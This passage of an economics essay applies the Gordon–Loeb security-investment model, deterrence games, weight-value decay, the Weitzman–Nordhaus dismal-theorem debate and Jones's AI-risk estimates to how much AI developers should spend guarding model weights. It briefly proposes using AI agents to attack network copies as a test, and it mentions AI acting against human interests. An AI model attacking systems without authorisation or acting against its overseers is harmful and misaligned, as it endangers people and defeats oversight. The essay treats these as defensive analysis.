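| 1 in 100 | $110 billion | $1.38 billion | 1.3% | 6% |

The best budget almost quadruples between the second row and the last. The model cannot show which row is right, because it takes the probability as an input.

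Underestimating the chance costs society more than overestimating it. If the true chance is 1 in 100 and society spends as if it were 1 in 1,000, the extra expected harm exceeds the money saved by about $1.1 billion a year. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and society spends as if it were 1 in 100, it wastes about $490 million. A planner who considers both equally likely should use the average probability, which gives a budget of about $1.04 billion, much closer to the budget for 1 in 100 than to the one for 1 in 1,000. However, this calculation requires a finite average loss, which may not exist if the distribution of possible losses has a fat enough tail.

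The shape of the breach function is a guess too. If each dollar removed the same proportion of the remaining risk, with the first dollar just as effective as before, the best budget would be $300 million for the company's own loss. Including the 1-in-100 catastrophe would raise it to $539 million, instead of $1.38 billion under the original curve. If the original curve held but protection were only a tenth as effective, so that a was 1 per $1 billion, the company's own budget would rise only to $414 million, but the budget that includes the catastrophe would rise to $3.7 billion. At a twentieth of the original effectiveness, a company that counted only its own loss should spend nothing extra.

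### Harm that the company does not pay for

A company that considers only its own losses will stop spending at $347 million. In 2002 Gordon and Loeb left harm to outsiders for later work. They added it with co-authors in 2015, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016). Their extended model adds outsiders' losses to the company's own and applies the same stopping rule. For log-convex breach functions, the best spending for society is then below 37% of the combined expected loss.

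In the invented example, the company counts only its own losses, but this does limited damage if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The $347 million it spends already lowers the chance of theft from 20% to 4.5%, which protects outsiders as well. Spending that amount instead of $532 million makes society about $77 million a year worse off. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, the cost to society rises to about $2.4 billion a year. How serious private underspending is therefore depends on the chance of catastrophe, which is unknown.

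Liability law could make the company bear some of the outsiders' loss, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, considers a company worth $800 billion and a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. Because damages would bankrupt the company well before they reached its full market value, Baker assumes that it ignores any loss beyond $400 billion. With a disaster probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $500 million for society but only $40 million for the company. Assuming that safety spending has diminishing returns, Baker finds that the company would spend $13.3 million, although the best amount for society would be $35.2 million.

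Baker was responding to the policy writer Dean Ball, who had argued that companies have little incentive to prevent such disasters. Baker's arithmetic supports a milder conclusion. The company in the example has a twelfth of the incentive society would want, yet it spends more than a third of the ideal amount, because the first dollars reduce the risk most. But the calculation favors the company by assuming that courts could trace the whole disaster to its model. Victims of an epidemic might never learn that a stolen model had played a part.

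A company can also choose to count harm to outsiders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The company also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Its directors could therefore defend a decision to use the larger L. But the duty to balance interests does not specify how much weight to give a stranger's loss, and stockholders still bear the cost of protecting outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices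 for safety. A regulator could address harm to outsiders more directly by setting a standard that every developer must meet.

### Defences that work only when complete

In the example, the first $100 million buys more protection than any later $100 million. That is plausible against criminals, who often give up when a login requires a second factor, but less so against a state that can attack through suppliers, employees and software at once. RAND's advice to finish one security level before starting the next reflects this problem.

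Suppose that spending less than $2 billion a year made no difference to such a state, and that spending $2 billion lowered the chance of theft from 20% to 2%. The company would reduce its own expected loss by $1.8 billion, which is less than the cost, so it should spend nothing. Including the 1-in-1,000 catastrophe doubles the saving to $3.6 billion, and society would want the company to spend the $2 billion. That is half of the combined expected loss, well above the 37% ceiling. Ignoring outsiders therefore reduces the budget to zero, compared with a reduction of about a third on the smooth curve.

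Gordon and Loeb assumed that companies could buy security in small increments. They pointed out that large fixed costs could raise total spending above the ceiling or rule out spending altogether. They left open whether the ceiling held for every smooth function that met their other conditions.

Gordon and Loeb's limit of about 37% of the expected loss does not hold for every function that meets their conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed counterexamples from the function S = v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the amount of spending that reduces the risk to zero. For values of k just above 2, the best spending can come close to 50% of the expected loss. Willemson then adjusted the function so that the risk never quite reached zero, which satisfied all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, and the best spending could still come close to 50%.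 If the function's second derivative doesn't have to be continuous, k can fall towards 1 and the best spending can approach 100%.

With k close to 1, each dollar removes almost the same amount of risk until none is left. If the expected loss is $2 billion and complete protection costs $1.9 billion, every dollar saves about $1.05, so the company should spend nearly the full $1.9 billion. The curve is not log-convex, because later dollars remove a growing proportion of the remaining risk. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou accept that the 37% rule fails in such cases.

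Willemson's curve fits best where a developer can close off a route of attack completely. Removing the last outside connection from a network might do this, which makes that final step worth more than the earlier ones. No developer can buy complete protection against every route, though, even at SL5. The 37% ceiling is therefore a reasonable check on a long list of small improvements, but a poor reason to reject a large project that works only when finished, such as an isolated data centre.

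### Attackers who adjust

Gordon and Loeb fix the probability of an attack in advance, but a thief who wants a particular AI model will look at how well its developer guards it before deciding how hard to try. Later work has relaxed other assumptions in the Gordon–Loeb model. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), for example, adapts it to attacks that come in bursts.

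Ebel and Mitra add such a thief. Their model descends from one that RAND analysts posed around 1951 about weapons attacking a defended target. The defender moves first and sets the probability s that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker then chooses the number of attempts, y. Each attempt costs c, and one success is enough to gain G. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^y.

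As the defender spends more, the attacker at first tries harder, because each attempt is less likely to work and the prize is still worth having. Past a certain point the attacker cuts back, and stops completely once s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G) or below. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that threshold the Price of Deterrence. The defender's best choice is always to pay the full price, spend a smaller amount, or spend nothing.

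In one illustration, both sides value the prize at 10 units, each attempt costs 1 unit, and 75% of attempts on an undefended system succeed. Gordon and Loeb's formula gives a best budget of about 1.7 units. The Price of Deterrence is about 6.9 units, and paying it is the defender's cheapest option. A defender who followed the older formula would spend about a quarter as much and leave the attacker with good reason to keep trying.

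Deterring a thief who wants model weights may cost far more. When an attempt costs little compared with the prize, its chance of success has to fall to roughly c/G, the cost of the attempt divided by the thief's gain. If a state valued a model at $10 billion and an operation cost $10 million, the top of RAND's range for a standard operation by a leading state, the developer would have to keep each attempt's chance of success below about 1 in 1,000. On the curve in the invented example, reducing the chance from 20% to that level would cost $19.9 billion a year, nearly twice what the company could lose. Criminals who can run an AI agent for $168 would be even harder to deter this way. If they hoped to gain $10 million, each attempt's chance of success would have to be below about 1 in 60,000.

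These figures exaggerate the difficulty somewhat, because attempts are not really independent and fear of sanctions or exposure may also discourage a state from making each one. But a government that wants a model for military reasons may keep trying long after a profit-seeking thief would have stopped.

The Gordon–Loeb model also assumes a single defender. If one company deters a thief, the thief may rob another company that owns a similar AI model. The first company then gets full value for its money, but society gets much less, because the thief still ends up with a similar model. From society's point of view, the first company can then spend too much, or at least spend in the wrong place, since protecting the weaker company would do more good.

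### How fast the weights lose their value

Gordon and Loeb treat L as a fixed amount, though they recognise that it would change over time. For weights it falls quickly, because competitors catch up. Once anyone can download an equally good model, a thief has little to gain from stealing the old one.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long this takes. For each major open-weight model, Raschka took the day its weights became public and looked back to the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. The lags at release include:

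| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, scored 337 on the index, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier.

Other measurements point to a similar delay. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. The lag may be longer for abilities that benchmarks measure badly. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests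 with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

A shorter useful life for the weights reduces the best budget. Suppose a theft on the day of release would cost the company the full $10 billion in the invented example, but the loss from a later theft would fall steadily to zero over four months. A theft on a random day in that period would cost the company $5 billion on average, and the best budget would drop from $347 million to $216 million. Some of the external harm would shrink as well, but harm from the most dangerous abilities would last longer than the commercial loss if the makers of open-weight models removed those abilities before release.

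Two things limit how much a developer can save on these grounds. First, Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who copies a model before its release gets a longer lead than these comparisons suggest, so the lead should be measured from the end of training. Second, access to the network keeps its value even though any one set of weights loses value within months, because the developer keeps adding new models and an intruder who stays hidden can copy each in turn.

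A developer can still use the decay to decide where to spend. It could give the strictest protection to unreleased models and those released in the past few months, and move older ones to cheaper systems that work without special procedures. Engineers who work only with older models would then not have to work under the strictest controls. The Gordon–Loeb model covers only one set of information at a time, so it cannot divide the cost of guards and software that protect both old and new weights.

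### What developers actually spend

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. It held $131 billion and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. At that rate, the $347 million budget in the invented example would be about 0.5% of annual revenue. The $1.38 billion budget would be about 2% of annual revenue, or about three-quarters of one quarter's adjusted operating profit. A company of this size could afford any budget in the first table, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to be limiting its security.

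None of the ten main points that Mowshowitz takes from the filing concerns a security budget, so they don't show how much of that money goes to protecting weights. Even a total for security would be hard to interpret, because it would combine the protection of weights with the protection of customers' data, offices and ordinary software. Gordon and Loeb observed that companies book much of their security spending as day-to-day operating costs, although it often works more like a long-term investment. The largest cost of strict security might not appear in the accounts. If isolating a network delays a new model by a month, the company earns less revenue, but its accounts don't attribute the difference to security.

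Outsiders can learn more from what the spending achieves. Assessments have placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below RAND's third level. A company could be there because it spends only as much as its own expected losses justify, but it could equally have decided to spend much more and still be waiting for the hardware. The assessments therefore can't show whether either company has chosen too small a budget.

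A company with complete accounts would still not know S. Gordon and Loeb admitted that there was no simple way to determine the probabilities in their model, and Willemson saw no reason to assume that any function in their two families matched a real case. RAND's expert scores are the closest thing to an estimate of S for model weights, but they are coarse and describe only one level of defence.

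A developer could now measure, rather than guess, the part of the curve that covers attacks through software. It could set an AI agent to attack a copy of its network 100 times, then add a new defence and repeat the test. At $168 for a typical run, this would cost about $34,000. If the success rate fell from 40% to 10%, the developer would know roughly how much the new defence had helped against that kind of attacker. The test would not cover spies or break-ins, and its results would go out of date with the next generation of models.

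## Putting a price on catastrophe: Weitzman, Nordhaus and Jones

A developer that counts harm to outsiders in its security budget needs a figure for that harm. In the invented budget under the Gordon–Loeb model, raising the chance of catastrophe after a theft from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 almost quadrupled the best level of spending, and the model can't be used to choose between those probabilities. Climate economists faced the same problem in the 2000s, when they argued about whether a small, unknown chance of an enormous loss has a sensible price at all. Charles Jones later applied similar tools to AI to estimate what share of national income should be spent on reducing the risk of catastrophe.

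### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down when people don't know how bad a catastrophe could be and have little experience of anything like it. He called the central result the dismal theorem.

The argument starts with how much people value consumption, meaning everything they use, from food to medical care. Weitzman measures this value, or utility, with a standard formula:

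U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η)

Here C is consumption, set at 1 today, and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. With η = 2, a common choice, utility is −1/C. Utility falls by 1 if consumption halves, by 99 if it drops to a hundredth of today's level, and by 999 if it drops to a thousandth. As consumption nears zero, utility falls without limit. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises in proportion to 1/C², so a society living on a hundredth of today's consumption would value it 10,000 times as much as people do now. Because utility has no floor, one terrible outcome can outweigh all the others. If there were a floor, even the worst outcome would stop mattering once it became unlikely enough.

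Weitzman then adds uncertainty about the future. He works with the logarithm of consumption, so that equal steps down are equal proportional falls. If these steps follow a bell curve with a known spread, extreme outcomes become rare so quickly that the calculation gives a finite answer. But analysts have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which for the climate means a limited number of studies. They therefore have to average over every spread that the data allow, including some very wide ones.

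That averaging turns a bell curve with an unknown spread into a Student's t curve, which has a fat tail that follows a power law. More data make the tail thinner, but it still follows a power law however much is collected. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a bell curve and a power-law curve to the same estimates of how far the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both give a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming, but the chance of at least 10°C is less than one in a million under the bell curve and 1.4% under the power law. Observations from the middle of the range cannot show which curve is right.

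The last part of the argument compares how fast probability falls with how fast harm rises as catastrophes get worse. In an invented example, each step cuts consumption to about 37% of its previous level, which makes an extra unit of consumption 7.4 times as valuable when η = 2. On a bell curve with a spread of one step, an eleven-step fall is about 36,000 times less likely than a ten-step fall, so probability falls much faster than value rises. On a power law with an exponent of 10, the eleven-step fall is only 2.6 times less likely, so value rises faster than probability falls. The same holds at every later step, so the sum of probability times value has no limit.

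The total measures how much people would give up today for one more certain unit of consumption in the future. Taken literally, an infinite total implies that society should give up nearly everything it has to reduce the risk slightly, but Weitzman did not recommend this. His practical conclusion was that anyone who leaves extreme outcomes out of a cost-benefit study should have to justify doing so. He also argued, contrary to the usual scientific instinct, that vaguer estimates of a disaster's probability should make people worry more, because the vagueness fattens the tail.

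No catastrophe has yet followed from stolen model weights, so an analyst estimating the spread of possible outcomes has even less evidence than a climate economist does.

### How special the conditions are

Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), a draft from the previous year, examines those conditions and finds that a fat tail alone is not enough for the theorem to hold.

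Nordhaus applies the power law to consumption instead of its logarithm. If the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to C^k, a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then infinite only if risk aversion, η, is at least k + 1, which requires a very fat tail or very strong risk aversion. In Weitzman's version, where the logarithm has the fat tail, any risk aversion makes the expected value infinite. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from a technical choice that the evidence can hardly settle.

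Nordhaus also looked at real economic collapses, using ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of cases and by more than half in 1.1%. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of the worst declines. From the distribution of these changes, Nordhaus calculated that the infinite result would require an η of about 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally observe. The very largest declines suggested a fatter tail and so a lower threshold, but there were few of them.

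This evidence is reassuring about wars and depressions, but less so about a global catastrophe. When one country collapses, others can still trade with it, send aid and take in refugees. And a record of surviving countries cannot include an event that leaves no survivors. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2021) examined three models' estimates of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of the models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates.

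A firm upper limit on the harm would also remove the infinity. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not warm the world by more than about 12°C. Weitzman replies that a limit on temperature does not limit the harm heat would do to people. The damage formula in Nordhaus's climate model, which he never intended for such temperatures, implies that 10°C of warming would reduce world output by 19%. If that loss came two centuries from now, it would be equivalent to the economy growing by 1.9% a year until then instead of 2%. Weitzman finds such mild damage hard to believe, and cites research suggesting that with 11–12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat could kill within hours at least once a year.

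Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. An expected loss can be enormous even when no available measure would reduce it. If nobody could deflect the largest asteroids, their size would be no reason to spend more on deflection. Likewise, a catastrophe that a model could cause without being stolen is no reason for its developer to spend more on guarding the weights.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the tail may be fat but denies that an extra unit of consumption could be infinitely valuable. Zero consumption usually means death, and people put a very large but finite value on avoiding death. If the value of an extra unit has a limit, its expected value is finite whatever the shape of the tail.

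Pindyck then shows that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. The example compares two probability curves for future warming, both of which give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed curve gives a 4.1% chance of exceeding 10°C, compared with 0.7% for the thin-tailed curve. But the thin-tailed curve makes moderate warming more likely, with a 36% chance of at least 2°C instead of 23%. The thin-tailed curve justifies more spending if the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising before consumption has fallen by about 90%, because the moderate cases then matter more. If that value keeps rising well beyond that point, the fat-tailed curve justifies more.

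A planner who knows only that the tail is fat therefore doesn't know whether to spend more. Pindyck adds that protection against a disaster can be justified even without a fat tail, as long as the disaster has a significant probability, the loss would be very large, and the protection works and is worth its price.

### A price on survival

Weitzman had already put a limit of this kind into the 2009 paper. It assumes that below some very low level of consumption, D, everyone dies, and that nothing can be worse. To choose D, Weitzman uses a parameter λ, which represents the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower chance of the end of civilisation. With η = 2, the two are related by

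D = 1/(1 + λ)

For an individual's own life, Weitzman takes λ to be around 100 times yearly consumption, which puts D at about 1% of today's consumption. For civilisation as a whole, λ is presumably much higher, but nobody knows by how much.

The same equations give a simple formula for the largest share of consumption that people would give up to remove a probability q of catastrophe:

share = qλ/(1 + qλ)

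Weitzman's example has λ = 1,000 and q = 0.5%, which gives 83% of consumption. The table applies the formula to other values.

| Chance of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |

The answer is no longer infinite, but it now depends on the limit. Multiplying λ by ten has the same effect as multiplying the probability by ten, and neither number comes from data. Weitzman acknowledged this, calling such limits arbitrary and warning that they leave "uncomfortably big numbers" that depend on parameters nobody understands. Weitzman thought the only real way out was solid prior knowledge that the damage cannot be too large. A developer whose model might help someone start an epidemic lacks that knowledge, unlike a retailer worried about a stolen customer list.

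### Jones's estimate for AI

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks and does not mean anyone would accept $10 million to die.

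Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes $10 million as a typical figure for American safety policy and applies it to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year of American economic output, which is about $85,000 per person. But the payment would protect all the remaining years of a person's life, so people could reasonably spread it over, say, 20 years, which comes to between 5% and 6% of output a year. The calculation counts only people alive today, so it does not depend on any view about future generations.

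The 1% is a guess. Jones notes that when a survey asked more than 2,500 AI researchers about existential risk, their median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. For comparison, he points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

Being willing to pay $100,000 to remove a risk does not mean that spending $100,000 would remove it. Jones therefore builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. If s is the share spent on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

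s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption per person, which is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, multiplying the three gives 1.8%, which would justify spending a little under 2% of GDP.

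For the main results, Jones assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that no amount of money could remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. These are assumptions rather than measurements, and the results vary a good deal when Jones changes them one at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
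| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The answer again depends heavily on the worst case the analyst allows. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

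These shares are hard to reconcile with the simpler calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, more than the $100,000 that people would pay to remove the whole risk. Yet in the model, that spending lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The mismatch seems to come from the units in the paper's March 2025 version. The model sets income over the whole ten-year period at 1, but its value of life is based on 180, a multiple of one year's consumption. With consistent units, even the first dollar in the main case would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best choice would be to spend nothing. If the starting risk were 5%, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth. The $100,000 figure is therefore much more reliable than the recommended shares of GDP, which depend on how much the spending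 reduces the risk as well as on how much people value their lives.

### From a country's budget to a developer's

Jones's figure covers every way AI might kill everyone. Jones distinguishes between people misusing AI and an AI acting against human interests, but does not estimate how much of either danger would come from stolen weights. Securing the weights would not stop someone from getting round the safeguards on the public version of a model or misusing an open-weight model. It also would not stop an AI from acting against human interests inside the company that built it.

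To turn the national figure into a value for one security measure, a planner has to multiply it by the share of the risk that runs through theft, by the part of that share that comes from this developer's weights, and by the proportion of the developer's risk that the measure removes. About 340 million Americans at $100,000 each would pay $34 trillion to remove the whole 1% risk. Suppose that one developer's weights account for a quarter of the risk from theft, and that a new measure would halve the chance of losing them. Spread over ten years, the measure is worth:

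| Share of the AI risk that runs through theft | Value of the measure per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | $42.5 billion |
| 1% | $4.25 billion |
| 0.1% | $425 million |

The first figure is more than half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The last is close to the $347 million that the company in the invented Gordon–Loeb budget would spend to protect its own profits. A planner could accept everything Jones says about the value of life and the size of the risk and still not know which row applies.

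Each amount is also the most that the measure could be worth, so the right budget may be much smaller. If a measure worth $4.25 billion a year costs $200 million, the developer should buy it and keep the difference. The measure is worth less if the thief steals from another developer instead or waits for a similar open-weight model.

Jones's figures for effectiveness do not apply to security either. Jones assumes that large reductions in risk cost a large part of a year's GDP, but a developer may be able to halve its chance of theft for a few hundred million dollars, which could make theft one of the cheaper AI risks to reduce. So if theft accounted for a tenth of the 1% risk, guarding the weights could still be worth paying for, even though the model justifies no spending on a risk of 0.1%.

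Jones observes that AI developers' decisions have huge effects on outsiders and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. The same reasoning supports Gekker and colleagues, who call for public money for security.

### When tiny probabilities swallow the budget

Multiplying probability by harm can lead to absurd results. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original utility formula, with no limit on the harm, the world should pay whether the chance of a collision is one in 10 billion or one in a number with a million zeros. Philosophers call this fanaticism. It also invites abuse, because a security salesman could justify any price by describing a bad enough disaster, however unlikely a sceptical customer thought it was.

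Putting an upper limit on the loss solves the problem in its extreme form. If the worst outcome is the death of all 8 billion people alive, and each death counts as $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-trillion chance of that outcome would be worth only $80,000, so the salesman could not use it to justify a huge price. Removing a one-in-a-million chance would still be worth $80 billion.

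Wherever the limit falls, the planner has to treat everything beyond it as equally bad. A planner whose scale stopped at a billion deaths would pay nothing to reduce a disaster's death toll from 8 billion to 2 billion. A planner who sets the limit at the death of everyone alive gives no weight to the people who would have lived later. Counting a trillion future people at the same $10 million each would raise the value of removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from $80 billion to $10 trillion. So people who agree that there must be a limit can still disagree about the budget by a factor of more than a hundred.

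Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. People often do this, and Nordhaus gives the example of a building code that plans for earthquakes likely to happen at least once a century and ignores rarer ones. A threshold keeps far-fetched scenarios from affecting the budget, even when the imagined harm has no limit. Weitzman objects that such thresholds are arbitrary and that a small, uncertain probability is not zero.

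Thresholds can also lead to different decisions depending on how an analyst divides up the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years, 1% of that risk comes from theft, and four developers contribute equally to the theft risk. Each developer then contributes about one chance in 400,000 a year. If each ignored annual risks below one in 100,000, none of them would act. Over the decade, they would together ignore a one-in-10,000 chance of everyone dying, an expected loss of $8 trillion at $10 million a life. RAND's 20% cut-off has a similar weakness when an attacker can try many times.

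Nordhaus suggests a test that doesn't require choosing a threshold in advance. In the earthquake example, the planner works out how far from a fault people should build if the code considers only once-a-century earthquakes, then repeats the calculation with once-in-1,000-year earthquakes, once-in-10,000-year earthquakes and so on. If the distance soon stops changing much, the planner can safely ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, the result depends on the rarest earthquakes and no cut-off is safe. A developer could test its security budget the same way, by adding progressively worse and less likely disasters. This would show whether the budget depends on those disasters, though not how likely they are.

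Weitzman would judge each danger by what people know about it. Astronomers can track asteroids and estimate how often large ones have hit the Earth, so the probability of a collision is small and fairly well understood. Weitzman put the chance of a climate disaster within two centuries thousands of times higher, mainly because there is so little evidence to limit the estimate. By this standard, a developer could dismiss the salesman's invented disasters but not the risk of a stolen model contributing to an epidemic, for which there is at least a plausible chain of events. The standard still leaves a lot to judgement. In 2009, Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of other possible catastrophes, but judged by intuition that none of them was nearly as serious as climate change.

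### Several catastrophes at once

AI is only one of the dangers that could justify spending a large share of a country's income on prevention. Pindyck gives the extreme example of 12 possible catastrophes, each of which people would pay 10% of GDP to prevent if it were the only one. Society can't spend 120% of GDP, so it has to consider them together.

Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) shows that the problem appears well before the total reaches 100%. In its simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen unless society prevents them, and each would halve future consumption. People with η = 2 would give up 33% of their consumption, now and in the future, to prevent one of them if it were the only threat. They would give up 40% if the other threat were still present, because they would expect to be poorer and would value what remains more highly. Adding the amounts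 for each catastrophe gives 80%, but people would give up only 60% to prevent both. The first sacrifice leaves them with less, so further sacrifices hurt more.

Now suppose each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption to prevent. Preventing either one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since people would pay 40%. But after preventing one, they would give up only a third of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% it costs. They do best by preventing one and accepting the other, even though the two are identical.

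Dealing with the worst catastrophe first does not solve this. Martin and Pindyck describe three threats that people would pay 50%, 37.5% and 37.5% of consumption to avert, while prevention costs 33%, 20% and 20%. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first. Preventing all three would be better than preventing the first alone, but the best choice is to prevent only the second and third.

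A long list of small threats causes the same difficulty. If people would pay 2% of consumption to prevent each threat and prevention costs 1.5%, every project on the list passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. With these figures, Martin and Pindyck find that society should stop after 17 projects when η = 2 and after six when η = 4.

This matters for programmes as large as the ones in Jones's results. A government that committed 15.8% of GDP to the danger from AI would have less to spend on pandemics or nuclear war, and each further sacrifice would be harder to bear. Jones suggests that other risks would barely change the calculation if they are small, but a small risk can still be expensive to reduce. By contrast, even a developer's security budget of $4 billion a year is less than 0.02% of American GDP, so an ordinary cost-benefit test can assess it on its own well enough, as long as there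 are not too many other such projects.

Martin and Pindyck also extend their method to measures that make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, as any security for weights would. Halving the likelihood is worth more than half as much as removing it. By their formula, people with η = 2 who would give up 60% of consumption to eliminate a catastrophe would give up about 43% to halve its likelihood. The method can also value a measure that reduces several dangers at once. If a thief could use the same stolen model to help design a virus and to break into banks, guarding the weights would lower both risks for a single price. An analyst who looked at only one of those risks would undervalue the protection.

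## American counter-terrorism spending: the case against planning for the worst

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States had to decide how much to spend to prevent a rare but enormous loss whose probability nobody knew. Intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that every security expert had expected dozens of similar attacks. Federal spending on homeland security rose from about $20 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009.

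Ten years after the attacks, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart concluded in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) that the extra money had not bought enough safety to justify it. Their article *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, published the same year, sets out the main calculation.

### The audit

Mueller and Stewart estimate the extra cost over the decade at about $1.1 trillion, excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Governments and companies spent $690 billion of this directly. The other $417 billion consists of indirect costs, such as lost economic output and the time passengers spent in airport queues.

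The Department of Homeland Security had never shown what the money achieved. One of its senior economists admitted in 2006 that "we really don't know a whole lot about the overall costs and benefits". When congressional auditors asked for a cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the country, the department agreed that the study would be useful but said it would be too burdensome. Mueller and Stewart searched the department's publications and found only one numerical estimate of how much any measure had reduced risk.

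They therefore made their own estimate, using a simple formula:

benefit = probability of a successful attack × loss from the attack × reduction in risk

They counted only the $75 billion a year that governments had added to security and intelligence budgets by 2009 as the cost. They assumed that the defences in place before 2001, together with a more watchful public, removed half of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%. They considered the 45% generous, because governments usually adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first. They then calculated how many attacks would have to occur for the benefit to equal the cost.

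| Loss from one attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | High estimate for the failed Times Square bomb of 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 (upper limit) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | About one a year |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear explosion at a port | One every 6 years |
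| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion at Grand Central Terminal | One every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart overstate their own result when they say that the new spending would have to stop all 1,667 of the smallest attacks. Stopping 750 attacks that would each have cost $100 million saves $75 billion, and 750 is 45% of 1,667. But even 750 a year is more than two a day, so their conclusion about small attacks still holds.

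The spending could pass the test if a nuclear attack were likely enough. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who thinks an attack is that likely should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, since most of the budget went to protecting against much smaller attacks.

### Break-even analysis

The last column of the table is an example of break-even analysis. The analyst works out how much risk a measure must remove to be worth its cost, then judges whether it could plausibly remove that much. This is useful when nobody can estimate the risk. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes that situation as a major blind spot in American regulatory practice.

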